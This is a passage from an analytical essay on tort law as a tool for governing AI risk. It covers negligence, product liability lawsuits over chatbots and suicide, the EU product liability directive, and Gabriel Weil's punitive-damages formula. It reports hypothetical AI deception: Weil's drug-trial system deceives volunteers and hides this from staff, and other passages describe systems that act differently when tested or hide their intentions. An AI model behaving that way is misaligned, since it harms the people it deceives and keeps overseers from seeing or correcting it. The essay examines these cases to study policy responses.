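Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers currently impose risks on other people without paying for them. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because each ton does roughly the same damage, but they cannot easily measure how much risk each decision by an AI company adds. He also expects AI harms to be easier to trace to particular systems than climate damage is to particular emitters. For harms too large for a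 developer to compensate, he would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed the same danger.

Weil's best argument concerns the missing probabilities. A regulator who decides how strict a rule should be must also judge the size of the risk, and she does so before anything has gone wrong. A jury decides later, when it can examine how a particular system failed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks uncertain numbers count only against liability. However, it depends on a smaller failure coming first, because the jury's better information arrives too late if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Weil accepts that liability works poorly when smaller failures are unlikely to give warning of a catastrophe.

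The two sides agree more about negligence than their papers' titles suggest. Weil thinks negligence liability would only make developers adopt well-established precautions, when nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. He prefers strict liability, partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care required. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see advantages in strict liability, but fear that it could discourage useful innovation because developers would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit went to others. Weil answers that governments can subsidise those benefits separately. He would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that an overconfident company would have to convince an insurer that the risk was acceptable.

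Negligence law can also discourage the research that would make probabilities easier to estimate. A developer that studies how criminals might use its model creates documents that a claimant can later show to a jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such studies or treat them as evidence of care. California's SB 53 partly imposes such a requirement by making large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments.

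## Product liability for AI systems

Product liability differs from negligence in that jurors judge the product rather than how carefully the developer behaved, so a developer that took care throughout can still be liable for releasing a defective model. How much the probability of harm matters depends on which definition of a defect the court uses.

### Tests for a defective design

The American Law Institute adopted the risk-utility test in its Third Restatement on products liability (1998). Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". As under the Hand formula, a design can be defective because of an unlikely harm if the harm is severe enough or the alternative is cheap enough.

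States differ on who has the burden of proof in design-defect cases. Many require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This difference matters most when nobody knows the probability of harm, because whoever has the burden of proof loses. Like the strong precautionary principle, California's rule puts the burden on the manufacturer, but it applies only after the product has hurt somebody.

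The older consumer expectations test makes a design defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors don't have to estimate a probability or consider another design. They can decide that a toaster should never explode even if they don't know how often toasters do. The test works less well for products that few people understand. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed her ankle injuries on the way a wheel had collapsed into her car in a collision. California's highest court held that jurors should use the risk-utility test in such a case, because people don't learn from everyday driving how a wheel should behave in a crash. Florida's highest court kept the consumer expectations test in a 2015 asbestos case and declined to require proof of an alternative design.

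A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn people about a foreseeable danger. Printing a warning costs little, so even a tiny risk can require one. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man contracted polio from a vaccine that carried a risk of roughly one in a million. The Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer should have made sure he was warned. At his age, the chance of catching polio without the vaccine was about as small, so he might sensibly have refused it.

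Courts don't require warnings about every remote danger, partly because people stop reading long lists. The claimant also has to show that a warning would have changed the outcome, which would be hard after most of the catastrophes covered by state AI laws. For example, a terrorist would not give up a useful model because of a warning, and the victims would never see it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

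Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months and talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots.

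His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. She alleged that Google had refused to release that chatbot in 2021 for safety reasons, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much into a chatbot's words.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Character.AI was a service, not a product. The judge let most of the claims proceed. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and one had rejected a product claim over the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for that reason. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a claimant blamed an accident on the app's design. The judge applied this distinction between design and ideas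 to Character.AI, so Garcia could bring product claims over the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

That distinction is harder to apply to a language model than to a ride-hailing app. Through training, developers influence what a model tends to write, so a tendency to encourage a distressed teenager is arguably both a design choice and content.

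The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida law imposes this duty on anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" and can control it, and the judge did not ask how large the risk was. The defendants objected to the warning claim on the grounds that Garcia had not shown a habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's use of technology. The judge held that it was enough to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger.

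The judge ruled before hearing any evidence and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. The judge did answer that question for claims about the app's design, but other courts don't have to follow her.

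### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they rely partly on the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The test suits their case because jurors need no engineering knowledge to decide how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

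OpenAI disputes that product liability applies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the company's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". California's courts have not settled whether product liability applies to software. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes this as a negligence verdict, which does not depend on whether a social media platform is a product.

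In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated the Raine case with 11 others, although Adam Raine's father had opposed this. The judge also paused all 12 cases until another judge took over. In late 2026 they were still pending, and none had gone to trial on whether ChatGPT is defective.

OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where survivors and victims' families sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told a federal court that it was not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT was not a product. After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). These suits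 are closer than Raine's to the catastrophes that worry legislators, because the victims were strangers and a third party committed the crime.

### Counting the harm

The chatbot suits concern harms that have happened more than once. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination were wrongful death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private claimants in one week of October 2026.

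Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often people are hurt, because publicity leads more people to sue. OpenAI has better data. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, the number in the claimants' request for coordination, that is about a million people a week. This figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been suicidal anyway and some may have got help because of it. Researchers could study the harm by comparing what happens to similar people who use different versions of ChatGPT.

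OpenAI reported that an updated model responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, but a jury could use such results to judge how much a different design would have helped.

Suppose a million vulnerable users each have a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying because of a chatbot, or 20 expected deaths a year. If a safeguard costs $30 million a year and prevents half of those deaths, it prevents $100 million of harm at $10 million per life, so a design without it would probably be defective. Lawyers could dispute every number, but the next year's records would help show which estimates were right.

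There are no such records for a pandemic caused with AI. If the chance of one is the same every year, p, the chance of getting through the four years since ChatGPT's release without one is

(1 − p)⁴.

The chance of four quiet years in a row stays above 5 percent until the yearly risk, p, exceeds about 53 percent. Four quiet years are therefore too few to tell a yearly risk of one in a million from a yearly risk of one in three.

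### A catastrophe without precedent

The risk-utility test covers only foreseeable risks, so after an unprecedented disaster the parties would first dispute how specifically the developer should have foreseen it. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses the view that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. He agrees that this helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the user.

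As in negligence cases, developers would struggle to argue that the use of their models for biological weapons or cyberattacks was unforeseeable. The argument would be stronger if a disaster came about in a way nobody had described. A California statute, AB 316, bars developers from defending themselves simply by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but claimants still have to prove their case.

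The consumer expectations test would be poorly suited to a disaster caused by a model that escapes human control, because users have no everyday experience of such models. Developers' public warnings could also weaken the claimant's case, since a product is defective under this test only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer expects, and consumers would expect a danger they had all heard about.

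Developers could also raise a state-of-the-art defence, arguing that nobody could have known about the danger or built a safer product at the time. New Jersey's highest court rejected such a defence in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a case about asbestos warnings, and held manufacturers responsible for dangers that they said nobody could have discovered. Two years later, after much criticism, the court limited that decision to the circumstances of the case. Courts now usually judge a product by what was knowable and feasible when the company sold it.

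Requiring claimants to name a safer design that was available produces a perverse result for the most serious AI risks. If a developer releases a model that no known technique can reliably control, the claimant may be unable to name such a design. The developer therefore has a stronger defence when engineers know less about controlling these models.

Courts rarely accept not selling a product as an alternative design, so the argument that the company should not have released the model would probably fail. The Third Restatement leaves room for an exception when a product is so dangerous and has so little use that no reasonable person would sell it, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A model that hundreds of millions of people use for work would be too useful to qualify.

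### An alternative design for a general-purpose model

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, have suggested one kind of alternative. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for coming off her seizure medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out in their complaint that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but give the guidance on medical advice lower authority. They argue that OpenAI could have prohibited advice on prescriptions just as firmly.

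This is good evidence that the company could have written a stricter rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have been worth having. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and a model that refused to discuss prescriptions would fail people with harmless questions as well as people in Wan's position. A narrower rule against drawing up plans to stop taking an essential drug would be easier to defend.

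In California, a claimant in a strict liability case can show the jury a design change that the company made after the injury. That could matter for software, which companies revise constantly. The claimant would still have to answer the objection that nobody knew how to make the change earlier.

For a catastrophic risk, the alternative might be a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, stricter checks on who can use the model, or a model with some abilities removed. All of these would affect the model's other uses. If people send a model a trillion requests a year and a filter wrongly refuses one in 10,000, it blocks 100 million harmless requests a year. If each refusal costs the user $1, the filter has to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worth it, even if it costs the developer nothing. Removing an ability may cost far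 more, because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a computer system also helps its owner repair it. The developer could then argue that the claimant is describing a different product.

### The need for an injury

A claimant must have suffered an injury to collect damages, not just been exposed to a risk, and some courts interpret "injury" narrowly. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed gambling addiction claims against DraftKings, holding that product liability under New York law requires a physical injury. American courts also generally reject product liability claims for purely financial losses. A cyberattack that stopped thousands of businesses from trading might therefore leave many of them without a product liability claim, even if the total loss were over $1 billion.

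Victims don't need to have used the product to sue. Florida's highest court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. One of the cases coordinated with Raine's is on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* recounts. A person injured in an AI-assisted attack could bring the same kind of claim.

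### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while OpenAI is contesting in American courts whether its software is one. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for professional purposes, so a utility whose equipment was wrecked in a cyberattack would have to sue under some other law.

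Information on its own still isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that bad advice in a column did not make the newspaper defective. The column had recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its model's answers are like that column, and a claimant would reply that the fault lay in the software that generated them.

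A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. This test can allow claims based only on a well-documented risk. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a patient's pacemaker can count as defective if it belongs to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the particular device would have failed. The manufacturer could have to pay for the operation to replace it.

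The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive helps her with several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- A court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
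- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, causation or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

These rules address the problem that the company holds the records and few victims could explain how a model produced a particular answer. National courts will have to decide how high a probability is sufficient. In the earlier example, where AI made an attack 1.4 times as likely, the chance that AI was responsible was 29 percent, so a claimant with only statistical evidence might still fail.

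A presumption determines who wins when the evidence about a past event is incomplete, but it doesn't help anyone predict future events. Suppose a product caused the injury in 60 of 100 similar cases. If a court presumes causation in all 100 and the defendant cannot rebut it, the judgments will attribute 100 injuries to the product, and an official who used them to estimate the danger would overestimate it by two-thirds. After a first catastrophe there would be only one case to count, and presuming that a model had caused it would not show whether the chance had been 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

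Under the development-risk defence, a developer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product meant that nobody could have discovered the defect. Member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not usual industry practice or how probable the danger seemed. A developer therefore could not rely on the defence for a claim over a published vulnerability that its staff had dismissed as unlikely to matter. The defence would be stronger if researchers had warned in general terms about losing control of AI but nobody could have found the flaw that led to it.

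The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made causation easier to prove in claims that require fault, which could have helped people harmed in ways that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination in hiring. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

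### The AI LEAD Act and New Jersey's A5607

Two American bills would also treat AI as a product. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings, breaches of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Except in warranty claims, the claimant would have to prove that the product was defective.

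New Jersey's A5607, introduced in October 2026, goes much further. It would make a chatbot's provider liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The National Law Review contrasts this with the state's current law, under which a claimant must prove a defect and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no practical alternative design existed. The bill doesn't make clear whether either rule would still apply. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, but neither house had yet passed it.

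Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could discourage useful innovation, and their concern applies to this bill. If a chatbot's medical advice saved 100 users and killed 10, the provider would owe damages for the 10 deaths, even though a jury applying the risk-utility test might well find nothing wrong with the design.

The bill would do little about catastrophes, because the strict duty protects only users. A user who followed a chatbot's bad advice about a recipe could sue without proving a defect, but if a criminal used a chatbot to start an epidemic, the victims would have to rely on other law.

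### Ball's case against steering by liability

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thinks that liability should not be used to radically change how companies behave. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that judges and juries have a poor record on technical questions, and that AI will require them to decide more such questions. He also considers the growth of American strict liability a failure, partly because courts overrode how buyers and sellers had divided risks by contract.

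Events since then give his concern some support. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October did not wait for federal rules. If the attorneys general win, courts in eight states could decide how one chatbot should behave. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that such litigation could extinguish the AI industry, but allows that early victories like Garcia's may lead nowhere.

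One reader told Ball that ordinary people have little power over the contracts they accept, and Ball was sympathetic. Catastrophes raise a stronger objection. The people killed in an AI-assisted attack would never have made a contract with the developer, so they could not have bargained over the risk or declined to use the product.

The same reader doubted that a standard of reasonable care would change anything, since AI companies could always justify what they had done and courts could not tell whether the companies' safety measures worked. This objection assumes the same weakness in courts that Ball complains about, but it supports Weil's preference for strict liability. Under strict liability, courts would still have to decide what caused the injury, which can be just as technical.

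Ball's historical argument is harder to assess. He told readers that strict product liability was unique to the United States, and one replied that Britain has had it since the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The rest of the European Union adopted it under a 1985 directive. If the American system failed, as Ball argues, the cause may be something other than strict liability, such as jury trials or the size of awards. When the reader suggested that liability had also made products safer, Ball answered that he could not prove a negative.

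Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an alternative. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. The certifiers would have to judge the same unlikely catastrophes that Ball does not trust juries to judge. They could employ experts and assess the risks before anyone was hurt, but if they were wrong, victims of that misuse would have lost their claim against the developer.

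## Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could pay the damages or nobody would be left to sue. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents.

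In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, and it can't lose more than it owns. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $80 billion, so the company has reason to take a gamble that is bad for the world.

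Much smaller disasters are also uninsurable. Weil says that the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, but he would now start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more coverage. Developers would pay ordinary compensation for losses below the threshold and punitive damages for the risk of losses above it.

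### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's first step is to make developers liable without proof that they were careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI developers to a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way and rarely ask whether they should have waited before releasing a model.

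American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. The commentary to the Second Restatement comes close to the low-probability, high-impact argument, because an activity can qualify under it even if the harm is comparatively unlikely, provided the potential harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion.

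Judges don't extend strict liability to every hazardous activity. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Posner refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical through the Chicago area, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. This reasoning supports Weil's argument when a model behaves dangerously in a way nobody knows how to prevent, but weakens it when a developer has failed to guard a model against theft, since negligence law already covers that.

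TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, objects that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. The objection has some force for AI in general, which hundreds of millions of people use without incident, but less for training the most capable models, which only a few companies do. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they don't know what it can do. But a judge would have to find the risk highly significant, which experts dispute, and Weil concedes that courts are currently unlikely to do so.

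### Near misses

In Weil's main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the staff. Some of the participants fall seriously ill and sue.

Under strict liability, the injured people would recover compensation. Weil thinks the developer should pay more, because the system was pursuing a goal the developer never intended, and the developer couldn't have been confident that the failure would be so limited. A more patient system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

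Courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation, but ordinarily only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement. He builds on an economic analysis by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. Under their rule, if victims successfully sue for one in every four injuries, the defendant pays four times the harm each time. Courts didn't adopt this rule. Weil's proposal would be a bigger change for them, because Polinsky and Shavell's defendant caused the other three injuries, while Weil's developer would pay for a catastrophe that never happened.

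### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive award to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

- S is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, judged at the time the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm from accidents small enough to compensate.
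- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss and a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that does $10 million of compensable harm. N is then $100 million and CT is $1 million. With only one kind of accident, EP and EA are equal. If the accident happens, its victims together receive punitive damages of

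$100 million × ($10 million / $1 million) × 1 = $1 billion,

a hundred times their compensation. Before the release, the developer faces a 1 in 10 chance of paying this, so it expects to pay $100 million, exactly the harm it risks.

Weil applies the formula differently in his exchange with van der Merwe and colleagues. He supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He divides the $2 billion of expected harm among the participants, giving each $20 million. This charges the developer for the full expected harm only if the accident that injured them was certain to happen. If it had a 1 in 5 chance, each participant would have to receive $100 million.

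Weil's account of the formula has the same problem. He defines CT as expected harm, but suggests that juries could calculate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. In the $1 billion example, that would reduce the award to $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for a $100 million risk.

The elasticities matter when a system can cause several kinds of accident. Suppose half the expected small harm comes from deceiving people and half from errors in arithmetic, with elasticities of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. A $10 million accident would then bring punitive damages of $1.8 billion if deception caused it and $200 million if bad arithmetic did. The developer would have much more reason to work on deception, where the same precautions also make a catastrophe less likely. But the elasticities only divide the total punitive damages among accidents,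 so the developer would still owe the whole of N even if every small accident had little to do with the catastrophe.

### Who would estimate the probability

Weil expects each side to bring experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries do with other technical evidence. To estimate N, he suggests that researchers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate how likely the system is to be capable of it and how likely a capable system would be to do it. A 1 in 10 chance that the system is capable, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would then act, gives the 1 in 10,000 in the example.

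Testers can examine capabilities fairly directly, but rare behaviour is much harder to measure. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, three times the rate just assumed. A system that can tell when it is being tested may also behave differently afterwards.

The award changes in proportion to these estimates. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the victims of the $10 million accident receive $10 billion, about as much as anyone can insure. If it is 1 in 100,000, they receive $100 million. The value placed on the loss matters just as much. Posner's $600 trillion for human extinction is less than a hundredth of the $80,000 trillion reached by valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each. Existing law could produce an even lower figure, because wrongful death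 damages in almost every state exclude the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He wants legislatures to change it, although he doubts that a judge who accepted the rest of his argument would apply it so literally.

Weil replies that individual juries don't have to be accurate. Developers respond to the award they expect, so verdicts that are too high and too low cancel out if jurors aren't biased in one direction. This is true, but it would be hard to find out whether jurors were biased, because the catastrophes whose risk they were estimating would almost never occur.

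Regulators have to judge the same risk with less information, as Weil argued against van der Merwe and colleagues, but they can often use a rougher estimate. A regulator can require a cheap test if the risk is above a low threshold, whereas a jury using Weil's formula needs a figure for N, and the award varies with that figure.

Weil's claim that juries know more is also in tension with his definition of N. Jurors are supposed to use the estimate a reasonable person would have made before the accident, without raising it because the accident happened. He says in the interview that a failure can still reveal what the developer knew or should have known. That seems right if the lawsuit uncovers old test results or ignored warnings, but jurors would have to use such evidence without letting the accident itself raise their estimate of how likely a catastrophe had been.

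A fixed rule would leave less room for discretion. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that raises punitive damages with the number of items the accident meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks this formula is arbitrary, because it gives the items equal weight and treats matters of degree, such as how much a system improves itself, as yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk well, but doesn't think anyone has one yet.

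### Suppressing the small accidents

A developer that fears these awards might try to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. For instance, it might train its model not to lie in drug trials but not make the model more trustworthy elsewhere.

The formula partly prevents this. Suppose the developer reduces the chance of the $10 million accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. CT falls to $100,000 and the punitive award rises to $10 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages are still $100 million, so it saves only on compensation.

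This works only while the developer can pay. If the chance of an accident falls to 1 in 1,000, the award should be $100 billion. A developer that could pay at most $10 billion would expect to pay $10 million, a tenth of the harm it risks. If it eliminated small accidents, it would pay nothing. Jurors would also have to estimate how likely the accident had been. If they based the award on the harm actually done instead, the developer would benefit from the first accident it prevented.

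Weil acknowledges the danger but sees no strong reason to think it likely. The danger depends on whether the same research makes both ordinary accidents and extreme harms rarer. In a model of AI-powered products, Chen finds that making developers pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can be beneficial. But where research can be aimed specifically at the extreme risk, liability can't produce the best result and regulation may do better.

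### Catastrophes without a warning

The award in each near miss has to equal the loss from the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. The $1 billion example assumes a thousand near misses. With only ten, the award would have to be $100 billion. Some catastrophes may have no near misses that anyone could sue over.

In Weil's general version of this calculation, punitive damages can cover losses up to 1,000 times the insurable limit if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times the limit if there are ten. With a limit of $10 billion, the maximum losses covered would be $10 trillion and $100 billion, respectively. Covering extinction, which Posner values at $600 trillion, would require 60,000 near misses per extinction.

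Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that a very capable system might either cause no trouble or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would act early because they had narrow goals, and that others might try to take control and fail. He added that lawsuits don't need to be frequent, or even to happen, as long as developers expect them. But if developers expect no near misses, they won't expect to pay punitive damages either. Weil said that governments might then need to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. His proposal is therefore weakest against systems that can hide their intentions, which are among the most dangerous.

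### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that his new car had been repainted before sale. He won $4,000 in compensation and, after a reduction on appeal, $2 million in punitive damages. The justices found the punitive award grossly excessive. They told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the actual or potential harm, and the penalties that legislatures had set for similar misconduct.

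The punitive awards Weil proposes would do badly on all three criteria. A developer could owe $1 billion without having been careless, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in the example is 100 to 1, and California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The justices were stricter about ratios in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where they struck down $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. They held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. A limit of nine to one would cut the $1 billion award to $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $9 million for a $100 million risk.

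Some precedents do support high multiples, as Weil notes. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. The lead opinion used the example of a man who fires into a crowd but breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands. The example closely resembles Weil's near miss, except that the gunman was reckless.

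*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a harder obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that jurors may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't parties to the case, although they may consider danger to the public when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Only potential harm to the plaintiff counts towards the ratio, and nearly all of N in Weil's formula is harm to other people. A plaintiff could argue that extinction would have killed her too, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a life worth $10 million adds only $1,000. Oregon's highest court later upheld the widow's award on a point of state law, but the rule against punishing harm to nonparties remained.

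Weil's main reply is that a statute could give developers fair warning that they would have to pay for uninsurable risks. This addresses one concern in *BMW*, that defendants should know in advance what penalty they face, but it doesn't address *Williams*. A legislature might do better to have the state, which can act for everyone in danger, collect the money as a civil penalty for creating the risk, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Weil would already divert part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, which would also avoid giving each participant in a drug trial $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

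### Bills since 2024

Weil expects the change to punitive damages to come from legislatures if it comes at all, although he admits that they almost never make it easier to sue. So far they have shown more interest in strict liability. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025), he supported a Rhode Island bill that would hold developers liable when an AI system harmed people who weren't using it and the user wasn't at fault. He didn't mention punitive damages there, but he was still advocating them in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

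In February 2026, Rhode Island legislators introduced a similar bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). It would make developers liable, however careful they had been, if an AI system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it. The developer would escape liability if the user had caused the harm intentionally or carelessly, or if the system had met the standard expected of a person doing the same job. Nobody would have to decide how dangerous AI development is. The participants in Weil's drug trial could probably recover their $10 million, because a human recruiter who deceived them would be liable. But the bill does not provide for punitive damages, so the developer would pay nothing extra for having risked a catastrophe.

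New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a strict liability bill in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8833*, 2025). It uses the same computing and cost thresholds as California's vetoed SB 1047, and BillTrack50's *NY A08833* lists it as in committee in January 2026. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit liability. OpenAI backed that bill and called for a single federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

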